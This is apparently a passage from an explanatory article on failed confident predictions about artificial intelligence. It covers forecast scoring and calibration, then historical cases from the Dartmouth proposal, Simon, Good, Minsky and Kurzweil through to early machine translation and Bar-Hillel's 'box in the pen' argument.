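# Failed confident predictions about artificial intelligence and why forecasters were overconfident

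## What counts as a failed prediction and how forecasts are scored

Researchers have forecast the future of artificial intelligence (AI) for about as long as they have tried to build it, and many of their most confident forecasts turned out wrong. Some gave a date, usually for the arrival of human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can. Others said that no machine would ever manage a particular task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the forecasters' record "underwhelming". A forecast is overconfident if it is more certain, or gives a narrower range, than the forecaster's record or evidence supports. A forecast can be wrong without being overconfident, and telling the two apart requires checking what the forecaster claimed and how sure they said they were.

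Forecasters can err by expecting AI too soon, or by expecting it too late or never, and both errors count equally as failed predictions. Chess provides an example of each. In a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the prediction and notes that IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the opposite error in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, where he speculated that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. Deep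 Blue beat Kasparov but could do nothing except play chess.

### Four types of prediction

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) count any statement about future AI as a prediction if some possible evidence would show it to be false. They sort these predictions into four types, which overlap a little.

1. Timelines give a date for a milestone, as Simon did for chess.
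2. Scenarios are conditional. One of their examples predicts mass unemployment among ordinary people once human-level AI exists in a form that costs little to run and copies easily. Nobody can mark this wrong until the condition holds.
3. Plans claim that a particular course of action would succeed, for instance that scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer would produce AI. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, was a plan: ten men, two months, and a "significant advance" on problems such as language and abstraction.
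4. Claims about limits, which they file under "issues and metastatements", say that some approach faces an obstacle or that AI is impossible. Hofstadter's speculation belongs here. So do general statements about the whole field, such as the claim that AIs of almost any design would develop certain dangerous behaviours.

### Making a vague claim testable

Simon also predicted in his lecture that within ten years a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem, a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. The chess forecast is easy to grade because chess has a champion, but the music forecast is harder because Simon did not say which critics had to accept the music, how many, or whether they would know who had composed it. He mentioned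 that a "competent judge" already found the compositions of a computer at the University of Illinois aesthetically interesting, so a generous grader could have called the prediction half fulfilled when Simon made it.

In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015) uses what he calls the clairvoyance test. A question is well formed if someone who could see the future perfectly could answer it yes or no without asking what it meant. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had complained to Tetlock that people kept demanding to know the year in which computers would reach human-level intelligence, and grew angry when he called the question ill-formed. Tetlock agreed that it fails the test.

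Simon's music prediction could be judged true or false if it were reworded to say that by 31 December 1967, at least five of ten named critics, not knowing the composer, will judge a piece by a computer good enough for a public concert. This version is clumsier and narrower than what Simon had in mind, as such rewordings usually are. It also lacks a probability, and words are poor substitutes for one. Tetlock reports that people take "could" or "might" to mean anything from about 10% to about 85%. In 1961 President Kennedy's military advisers told him that a CIA plan to overthrow the Cuban government had a "fair chance" of success. The adviser who wrote the phrase apparently meant 25%. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes a workshop at which the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of professionals what probability the same phrase meant. Their answers ranged from 15% to 75%,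 with a median of 60%.

Philosophical claims about AI's limits must be treated differently because they often have no observable consequences. The philosopher John Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a statement that refers indirectly to its own unprovability. This argument does not imply that a machine would fail at any particular task. Armstrong and colleagues therefore look for the underlying intuition and extract a weaker but testable prediction, that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AIs. They warn against using this method to overstate the claims of an argument one dislikes or understate those of one's own, and they expect the extracted prediction to be less informative about the future than the original claim seemed.

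*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) is a recent example of good practice. It sets out ten forecasts in five areas, including video games and mathematics. Each area has an easier task with a roughly 80% chance of success by the end of the year and a harder one with a roughly 20% chance. One of the easier tasks is to play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, without special training for it. The author had provisionally scored all ten forecasts by August.

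Even then, a forecaster's score depends heavily on who grades the predictions. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his came true. The programmer Dan Luu checked a list that one of Kurzweil's admirers had cited to support that figure and arrived at 7%. Volunteer assessors working for Armstrong and colleagues found Kurzweil's predictions surprisingly good but his self-assessment very inaccurate. A gap that wide must come largely from different standards for what counts as "essentially correct".

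### Calibration and the Brier score

When forecasts include probabilities, we can compare those probabilities with how often the events happened. A forecaster is well calibrated if things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Weather forecasters are the standard example, since it rains on about 30% of the days when they give a 30% chance of showers.

Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score for such forecasts while working at the US Weather Bureau. In its common modern form, the score for a single forecast is

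(p − outcome)²

where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's Brier score is the average over all their forecasts, and lower is better. (Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so it ran from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.)

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
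|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

Because the errors are squared, a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. Someone who says 70% can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Someone who rounds up to 100% can expect 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse, even though they will be right most of the time.

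Good calibration alone is of little use, however. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Someone who forecast a 30% chance of rain every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would not have helped anyone decide when to take an umbrella. That person would have scored 0.21, worse than the actual forecaster's score of about 0.10, because the actual forecaster could tell likely wet periods from likely dry ones.

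A single miss is not enough to show that a forecaster is overconfident. If someone gives an event a 2% chance and it happens, the estimate may have been too low, or this may have been the one time in fifty. The miss is still evidence in favor of a rival who said 50%, because the rival gave the outcome 25 times as much probability. But showing overconfidence takes a series of forecasts. If ten out of fifty events given a 2% chance happen, the forecaster's estimates were clearly too low.

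A single outcome can prove a flat "will" or "never" wrong. Tetlock points out that claiming 100% certainty amounts to offering infinite odds, and a forecaster who does so can't blame a miss on bad luck. In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel considered the sentence "The box was in the pen", in a story about a child looking for his toy box. He wrote that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work out that "pen" here means a play enclosure. Today's language models can do this, so his prediction failed. Some people who say "never" may mean only "not for a long time", but readers can grade only the words on the page, and the forecaster could have chosen softer ones.

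### Two distortions in lists of failures

Knowing how a forecast turned out can make it look sillier than it was, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. Armstrong and colleagues recommend judging a forecast only on what people knew at the time. They applied this to the Dartmouth proposal and found it careful and well organised, the work of the people best placed to judge. Computers were already doing calculations that had once required highly skilled humans, and nobody had solid grounds for thinking that ordinary English would prove so much harder. They still fault the organisers for not saying which parts might be difficult.

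Hindsight affects the critics' memories too. After Deep Blue's victory, the computer scientist Ernest Davis recalled in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Hofstadter's chess speculation had seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979, but he added that hindsight might be deceiving him. The best protection is to read the original text. When a colleague asked for the source of the chess prediction, Simon (1998) gave the reference and advised him to read the whole article to understand the reasons. Quotations that circulate without their context tend to be the wildest, and some may not be genuine. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky denied making the most extravagant forecast that magazines attributed to him. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, concluded that people commonly exaggerate the hype of the period, though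 some of it was real.

The other distortion is selection. When a forecast has a deadline, people know when to check it. A forecast that something will never happen has no such date and fails only when somebody builds the thing, by which time most people have forgotten who ruled it out. A list of missed deadlines will therefore consist almost entirely of forecasts that predicted an advance too early, whichever way forecasters lean in general.

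Keenable's 2026 ledger, *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, lists one prediction from each of 23 forecasters, all but one of whom expected progress too soon. The exception is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of early AI, whom the compilers included because he argued that computers could not play competent chess; he lost to one in 1967. The lopsided result comes largely from the entry rule, which admitted only claims whose deadline had passed by 28 August 2026. The totals also depend on the counting rule. When Keenable counted every statement instead of one per person, the ledger grew to 44 misses by 30 people, including two that were too pessimistic.

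Such a list also makes very different forecasts look alike by giving each one a single row. In 1950, the computing pioneer Alan Turing made a forecast for fifty years ahead that depended on how much memory computers would have. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The ledger even includes an explicitly probabilistic estimate from Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, though its compilers acknowledge that the estimate was not a promise.

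Published predictions are a biased sample of what people expect. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why "soon" reaches print more often than "later". People who expect human-level AI within a decade are more worried or excited about it, and publishers prefer startling claims. Record-keepers can add to the bias. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires imitating human conversation, by 2029. One dataset recorded Kurzweil's prediction but not Kapor's opposing one. After comparing public statements with surveys, AI Impacts roughly estimates that these biases together shift the median forecast by less than a decade. The optimism of people who choose to work on AI may have a larger effect, which AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* roughly estimates at decades.

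Forecasters asked for numbers in advance sometimes err in the opposite direction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes contests from 2021 onward in which both professional forecasters and AI experts underestimated how fast AI systems would improve on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. No deadline was missed in those cases, so a list of missed deadlines would omit them. A fairer record keeps every forecast, including the successes. The State of AI Report, an annual review, keeps such a record of its own predictions. It has made 78 since 2018 and publicly graded 69 of them.

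### A short chronology of AI

For its first three decades, AI was mostly symbolic. Programmers wrote explicit rules and had computers search through combinations of symbols to prove theorems or play games. Muehlhauser places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. A rival approach used neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. Funding for this approach shrank after Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on the simplest networks in a 1969 book.

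An AI winter is a period in which funding and interest fall after AI fails to meet expectations. Many histories date the first to around 1973, when the US military's research agency cut its spending on AI and a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. The historian Nils Nilsson, however, describes the years from about 1975 as a boom. Expert systems, which apply if-then rules written by hand from the knowledge of human specialists, attracted heavy investment in the 1980s. AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" as a warning in 1984, near the height of that decade's boom. The second winter followed at the end of the decade, when the market for expert systems shrank.

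Neural networks had recovered some support by 2012, when one with many layers won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. This approach, called deep learning, soon dominated the field. Large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text, grew out of deep learning in the late 2010s and reached the general public with ChatGPT in November 2022.

By late 2026 the strongest models work as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

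## Forecasts of human-level machines, from the founders to 2012

### The Dartmouth proposal

Four researchers wrote the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop: John McCarthy, who taught mathematics at Dartmouth College; Marvin Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard; Nathaniel Rochester, who had helped design the IBM 701, an early mass-produced computer; and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had founded information theory. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. It split the problem into seven topics, including language, networks of artificial neurons, self-improvement and the role of randomness in creative thought.

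"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" (1955) acknowledged how little anyone knew. It speculated, for instance, that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules, but added that nobody had formulated this idea precisely or worked out examples of it. It gave no date for human-level AI.

Their boldest claim was that the "major obstacle" was nobody knowing how to write programs that made full use of existing computers. They allowed that these machines might also be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. The IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, about nine kilobytes. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, anyone who believed that such a computer could support AI was also assuming that most of the brain's processing was wasted. In 1955 nobody could disprove that assumption or had good evidence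 for it.

The proposal does not explain its authors' confidence, so Armstrong and colleagues reconstruct the reasons from their careers. Shannon had turned communication into a branch of statistics and had used simple logic to analyse switching circuits. Minsky had built a machine that simulated learning in a network of nerve cells. These men were used to taking a complicated problem, replacing it with a simple model, getting a theorem or a working device out of the model, and then making it more realistic. Intelligence looked like one more problem of that kind. Computers were also succeeding at skilled calculation, and it was natural to assume that anything people found easier would be easier for a computer too. (The opposite often turned out to be true, an observation now called Moravec's paradox.)

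The first of these reasons is an outside view, a forecast based on how similar past cases turned out. Its weakness is the choice of cases. The authors' earlier successes might have come from problems that happened to suit formal models, in which case further progress would be much harder. Philosophers had spent centuries finding human thought more complex than it first appeared, so someone who counted AI among the problems of philosophy would have made a far more pessimistic forecast from the same facts.

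The workshop was a poor test of the plan, because the plan was never carried out. McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that the organisers asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000 and received $7,500. The money came through in December, when most people already had firm plans for the summer. Some invitees never came, and most of the others made short visits that did not all overlap. "There was no real joint work," he wrote. The only results from working programs came from Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose program learned to play checkers, and from Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw. McCarthy called the direct scientific result "meager", though he thought the workshop had mattered because it gave the field a name.

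According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, McCarthy said at a conference in 2006 that the workshop fell short of his expectations mainly because AI was harder than the organisers had thought.

### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

Newell, Simon and Shaw's Logic Theorist was a program that looked for proofs of theorems in logic. It used rules of thumb rather than trying every possibility. For example, it compared its current position with the goal and chose a step that would reduce the difference. The program was the main evidence behind the most famous set of early AI predictions, which Simon presented on 14 November 1957 at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America. The printed version, Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), appeared early the next year.

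Simon also mentioned a program that had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, and another that played "a pretty fair game of checkers". He warned that such examples were "still very few". But he then said, as extracts in Conversable Economist show, that computers would be able to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". He gave no date for that, but he predicted that four nearer goals would be met within ten years.

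The first prediction was that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The second was that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. No computer had done this by the end of 1967. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, but people had supplied the conjecture.

The third prediction, about music that critics would value, was too vague to judge firmly. It failed by any demanding standard, since no computer had become known as a composer by 1967.

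The fourth prediction was that within a decade most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs "or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* gives this full wording, but the version in Conversable Economist ends at "qualitative statements". The shortened prediction would have been almost impossible to get wrong, because many psychological theories were already qualitative statements. Simon was actually predicting that his own approach would take over the discipline.

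Psychologists did not adopt the new approach that quickly, even in places that should have welcomed it. Gigerenzer and Goldstein read the 1960s reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, whose co-founder George Miller favoured the approach. As late as 1969, the center was not simulating thought on its computer. In 1965–66 the machine was in use for an average of 83 hours a week, of which 56 went on debugging and maintenance. Most of Simon's own colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, he recalled, also "did not become believers". Attitudes changed in the late 1970s, when personal computers reached psychology laboratories, and the idea that thinking is a kind of computation then spread widely. Simon was right about where psychology was heading, but he badly underestimated how long other people would take to adopt a new tool.

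The predictions drew criticism at once. The mathematician Richard Bellman objected that it was irresponsible to say machines "think", "learn" and "create" without explaining what the words meant. Simon and Newell replied in *Letter to the Editor* (1958), summarising his complaint as being that their predictions were "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". They answered that they had not explained the words because they used them in exactly the sense people do when describing humans. That makes it hard to defend the predictions today by reading them loosely.

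### Dates for human-level AI, 1959 to 1970

In 1960 Simon went further and wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser found that the passage comes from a discussion of which jobs people would still have in 1980. Simon expected this to depend on comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should do the work in which its lead is greatest or its disadvantage smallest. He thought people would keep jobs in rough, irregular surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, along with some kinds of problem solving and some face-to-face services.

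Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have been predicting human-level AI. The context does show that Simon did not expect mass unemployment. But comparative advantage applies even when one party is better at everything, so people could keep some jobs even if machines could do all of them. Simon also introduced the sentence with the word "technologically", to separate what machines could do from what would be profitable to have them do. Taken at face value, the technological claim was wrong by a wide margin in 1980. His economic forecast was better, since he saw that rough physical work would be among the last to be automated.

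I. J. Good, a British mathematician and codebreaker, gave several dates and usually said how unsure he was. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means between about 1972 and 1989. He was assuming that one would be built within a century, which he thought more likely than not. Such a machine could then design a better one, he wrote, and an "explosion" of progress would follow.

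In 1962 Good predicted that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, at a cost of between $50 million and $5 billion. He reasoned that the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equal to a human baby would cost many times more, he thought, but one equal to the baby Isaac Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. Nobody had built the lizard-level machine, and Good had no way of knowing whether money alone would be enough for the later stages. Other forecasters had more evidence but made a similar mistake, known as the first-step fallacy, by assuming that success on a simple problem would lead through continuous progress to a solution of the full one.

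By 1965 Good was saying only that an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, would more probably than not arrive before the end of the century. In 1970 he gave a date of about 1994, plus or minus ten years. All of these dates passed without such a machine. The 1965 forecast is the easiest to forgive, because someone who claims only better-than-even odds will often be wrong. The ranges he gave in 1959 and 1970 are stronger evidence of overconfidence because they were far too narrow, though he deserves credit for giving ranges at all.

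Minsky was at first more careful. In 1961 he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". He died in 2016, before any had clearly done so. In 1967 he wrote more confidently that he was "convinced" that within a generation few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines, and that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. By 1997 computers could beat the world chess champion but could not hold an ordinary conversation, so this forecast failed on any reasonable reading.

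The quotation that appears most often in histories of AI hype comes from a November 1970 *Life* magazine article by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and within months of reaching that level its powers would be "incalculable".

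There is some reason to believe the quotation. Darrach presented it as Minsky's own words and said he had checked the forecast with other researchers. Many of them found it a little wishful, and they commonly asked for 15 years instead. The quotation also fits the confident tone of Minsky's 1967 statement, though the date it gives is much sooner.

The evidence against it is stronger. Two histories of the field report that Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it and wrote a rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he said it was "made up". Bertram Raphael, who worked on Shakey and had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. He also said the team never demonstrated the robot for Darrach because they were changing computers. Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald".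 He wrote that Shakey could roam the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but according to one historian it could "barely negotiate straight corridors".

Minsky's account also has a weakness. He later said that around 1970 he had agreed with McCarthy that AI might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no source earlier than 1981 in which Minsky endorsed that view, and no copy of the rebuttal. Minsky may therefore have remembered himself as more cautious than he was. But a disputed sentence in such a careless article is poor evidence of what he believed, and the 1967 forecast, which he wrote himself, is enough to show overconfidence.

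### What other researchers expected

Not everyone agreed with these men. Shannon had signed the Dartmouth proposal, but in 1961 he said that tasks such as translation and recognising patterns might need "a different type of computer than any we have today". Two years later he asked what would happen if machines became smarter than people, though he thought this was far off and might never happen.

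At the same 1961 discussion, McCarthy and Minsky tried to win over John Pierce, a Bell Laboratories executive who said he was no expert on computers. Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704, a machine of the 1950s, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. He thought it possible, though doubtful, that with more memory the 704 could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Muehlhauser thinks he might have sided with the optimists if he had spent fewer than 15 hours studying the field at the time, and would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce if he had spent more than 40. He admits he can't know, because he read everything with the outcome in mind.

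The best evidence about the wider field is a poll from 1972. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Muehlhauser gives the results for when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human:

| Expected arrival | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% |
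| In more than 50 years | 42% |

The largest group gave the longest answer, and the first two groups were too optimistic. The fifty years ended in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, about half of the respondents to another question thought the risk of intelligent machines taking over human affairs was negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

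The famous forecasts look unrepresentative next to the 1972 poll. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares the poll with six public forecasts from before 1980, all of which put human-level AI less than 30 years away. The poll's median answer was 50 years, longer than in most of the ten surveys run between 2005 and the comparison, so the computer scientists of 1972 were, if anything, less optimistic than their successors.

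The poll has limits, however. It apparently offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected AI in 35 years had to choose one or the other. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were. The poll also came after the field had been through fifteen years of difficulties. Donald Michie, who directed research on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, wrote in the same 1972 article that working on robots was "a swift and certain cure" for the belief that everyday skills are simple. Researchers who learned this from their work may have been far more hopeful in 1957, but nobody polled them then.

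### A database of 95 timelines

Later forecasts are easier to compare because researchers have collected them. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had two people search for predictions published since 1950. They found 257, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reduced each of these 95 predictions to a single year. They used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the year given a 50% chance if the forecaster named one.

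The predicted dates were often fifty years apart, and their standard deviation was 26 years even without the seven that fell after 2100, so most of the forecasts had to be far from the truth, whatever it turned out to be.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that about a third of the forecasts put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. A cynical explanation might be that this range is close enough to make the work sound important but far enough away that nobody will check the forecast during the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying of old age. Of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 had named a date within five years of their expected death.

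Repeatedly predicting that AI is twenty years away can be rational, though. Suppose AI depends on an insight that has about a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it arrives within twenty years is then 50%. If it has not arrived after a decade, the chance for the next twenty years is still 50%, so an honest forecaster would go on saying "twenty years" indefinitely. Armstrong and Sotala make a related point about forecasts based on the growth of computing power. Such forecasts rest on the assumption that hard work and money will be enough, which makes progress fairly predictable, but nobody can schedule an insight. One of Armstrong and Sotala's examples was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859 that was still unsolved when they wrote. They note that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve such a problem.

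Many people have repeated the paper's best-known conclusion, that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, but it came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column recording who was an expert. The analysis had instead used a column recording how each forecast was reached, in which "expert authority" was one possible entry, so an expert who gave an argument for a date went into the non-expert group. Good, Kurzweil, Brooks and the roboticist Hans Moravec each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, acknowledged the mistake and credited its discovery to the decision to publish the data.

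Armstrong re-sorted the forecasts by the forecasters' occupations. "AGI researchers" here means people who work specifically on artificial general intelligence, another name for human-level AI.

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

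AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which uses a cleaned-up version of the dataset with 65 forecasts, finds that since 2000 the median AGI researcher has predicted a date 18 years earlier than the median for other AI researchers, though the groups are small. This doesn't show which group is more accurate, but it suggests that people who work on human-level AI expect it sooner, either because they know more or because optimists choose that work.

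Armstrong and Sotala also compared the 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed with the full set. Both showed the same cluster, which they took as a sign that recent forecasts suffered from the same faults. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a forecast can only have failed already if it was old or gave a short deadline, so the failures include too many short forecasts. AI Impacts argues that if the full set has the same shape, the recent forecasts must actually differ from the old ones. Comparing earlier and later forecasts directly is a better test. When AI Impacts did this, splitting them at the year 2000, the two groups looked much alike, which is some evidence that forecasters were not learning much from the passing decades.

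Muehlhauser's more basic objection is that the sample comes from too narrow a group to reveal much about other forecasters. Of the 65 forecasts in the cleaned-up version, 5 came from the earliest AI scientists and 18 from a close group of futurists who had met or corresponded since the 1990s, often on the same few mailing lists. Another 23 came from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Most of those interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website created by the Singularity Institute, and one of the institute's co-founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, belonged to the group of futurists. The searchers may have found the forecasts that were easiest for them to find. A search that began among machine-learning researchers could have produced different results, and the twenty-year cluster may partly reflect the habit of one community.

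### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Most of the forecasts in the database can't be graded yet, or concern one distant event. Kurzweil offers a better test because he also made many short-range predictions. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he predicted the technology of 2009, mainly by assuming that computing power would keep growing exponentially.

Armstrong and colleagues broke this description into 172 separate statements and recruited nine volunteers to judge them. Each volunteer received the statements in a random order and worked down the list as far as they were willing to go. One judged all 172. To be generous about the date, they counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers made 531 assessments in total:

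| Verdict | Assessments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Could not be classified | 58 | 11% |

That gives a success rate of 42%. A second group of volunteers was harsher, judging 57% of the statements false or weakly false, but their result deserves less weight because they did not work from a randomised list. Armstrong and colleagues found 42% impressive because many of the statements were specific. For example, Kurzweil had predicted that people would pool idle computers over the internet into virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. Random guesses would get very few statements like that right.

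In reviews of his own predictions, Kurzweil counted 102 of 108 (94%) as correct in one and 127 of 147 (86%) in another. He added that even the ones marked wrong "were not all wrong".

Kurzweil gave no probabilities, so his calibration is hard to measure, but we can calculate a Brier score by assuming he meant every statement as a certainty. Excluding the assessments that the volunteers could not classify, 52% were false or weakly false, which gives him a score of 0.52. That is about twice as bad as the 0.25 he would have scored by giving every prediction a 50% chance. This is a harsh way to read a book of popular futurism. If he had said that about half of his predictions would come true, he would have been well calibrated and still worth reading.

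Armstrong and colleagues conclude that Kurzweil's model, the steady exponential growth of computing, deserves more trust than his personal judgement. The trend gave him a good sense of what hardware could do, and he had some skill at guessing how people would use it, but he underestimated how often he was wrong. He believed he had been right nine times out of ten, so he had little reason to be less certain the next time.

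## Three claims that machines had reached a limit: translation, digital computers and neural networks

Early work on machine translation prompted predictions that were too optimistic and then, within a decade, too pessimistic. In 1954 its promoters expected working systems in three to five years, but by 1962 one of its best-informed critics wrote that machines would never translate nearly as well as a qualified human. Hubert Dreyfus claimed in 1965 that digital computers faced a similar limit, and in 1969 Minsky and Papert doubted that research on neural networks with several layers would be fruitful.

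### The Georgetown–IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English. One read "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (Plumb, 1954) described the event on the front page of the New York Times. Leon Dostert, who ran Georgetown University's language institute, had set up the project with IBM, and the linguist Paul Garvin had worked out the translation rules.

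The system had a vocabulary of about 250 word stems and endings, and six rules. Dictionary entries carried code numbers that triggered the rules, as the historian John Hutchins explains in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*. Russian puts the two words of "major general" in the opposite order, so the entry for *gyeneral* had the code 21 and the entry for *mayor* had the code 110. When the program reached a 110, it checked back for a 21 and, if it found one, printed the two words in reverse. It used other rules to choose between meanings. For example, the stem *ugl* can mean "coal" or "angle", and the program used the ending to select one.

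The rules could search only neighbouring items and choose between at most two English equivalents. Dostert and Garvin had also picked the sentences, a little over sixty, in advance. Most were about organic chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "TNT is prepared out of coal". There were no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses. Hutchins concludes that the system could have handled other chemistry sentences that followed the same patterns if someone had added the vocabulary. The sentences on general subjects, which the newspapers liked best, depended on codes the designers had written for this demonstration.

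Dostert cautioned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other, and he compared the event to the Wright brothers' flight at Kitty Hawk. But he predicted that "five, perhaps three, years hence" electronic translation in important areas of several languages "may well be" an accomplished fact. Cuthbert Hurd of IBM gave reporters the same estimate of three to five years for a computer designed specially for translating, and said the Georgetown scholars expected to finish the linguistic side by then.

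Dostert estimated that 100 rules would be enough to govern 20,000 words, which is 80 times the vocabulary of the demonstration with only about 17 times as many rules. This is a clear case of the first-step fallacy, because he had tested the program only on sentences that suited it and so had no evidence of how fast the number of rules would need to grow.

The demonstration did raise money. The Central Intelligence Agency provided about $400,000 over three years, through the National Science Foundation, and nearly $1.5 million later. The new research group studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

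### Bar-Hillel's argument from "the box was in the pen"

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel knew machine translation as well as anyone. In 1951 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave him the first research post in the field, to survey its prospects. By 1960 he had decided that fully automatic translation of high quality was "just a dream which will not come true in the foreseeable future". His proof, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), rests on the story about the toy box in the pen.

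Most languages use different words for a writing pen and a playpen, so a translator has to choose. Many researchers expected the surrounding text to show which meaning was intended. The mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had helped start the field, suggested that a machine could work out a word's meaning by looking at enough words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only for an intelligent reader. The story doesn't mention size, but people choose the playpen because they already know that a toy box is too big for a writing pen and small enough for a playpen.

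Looking for associated words doesn't solve the problem either. If a program translates "pen" as *plume*, the French word for a writing pen, whenever "inkstand" appears nearby, it will translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but "The inkstand was in the pen" incorrectly, because "pen" there means an enclosure.

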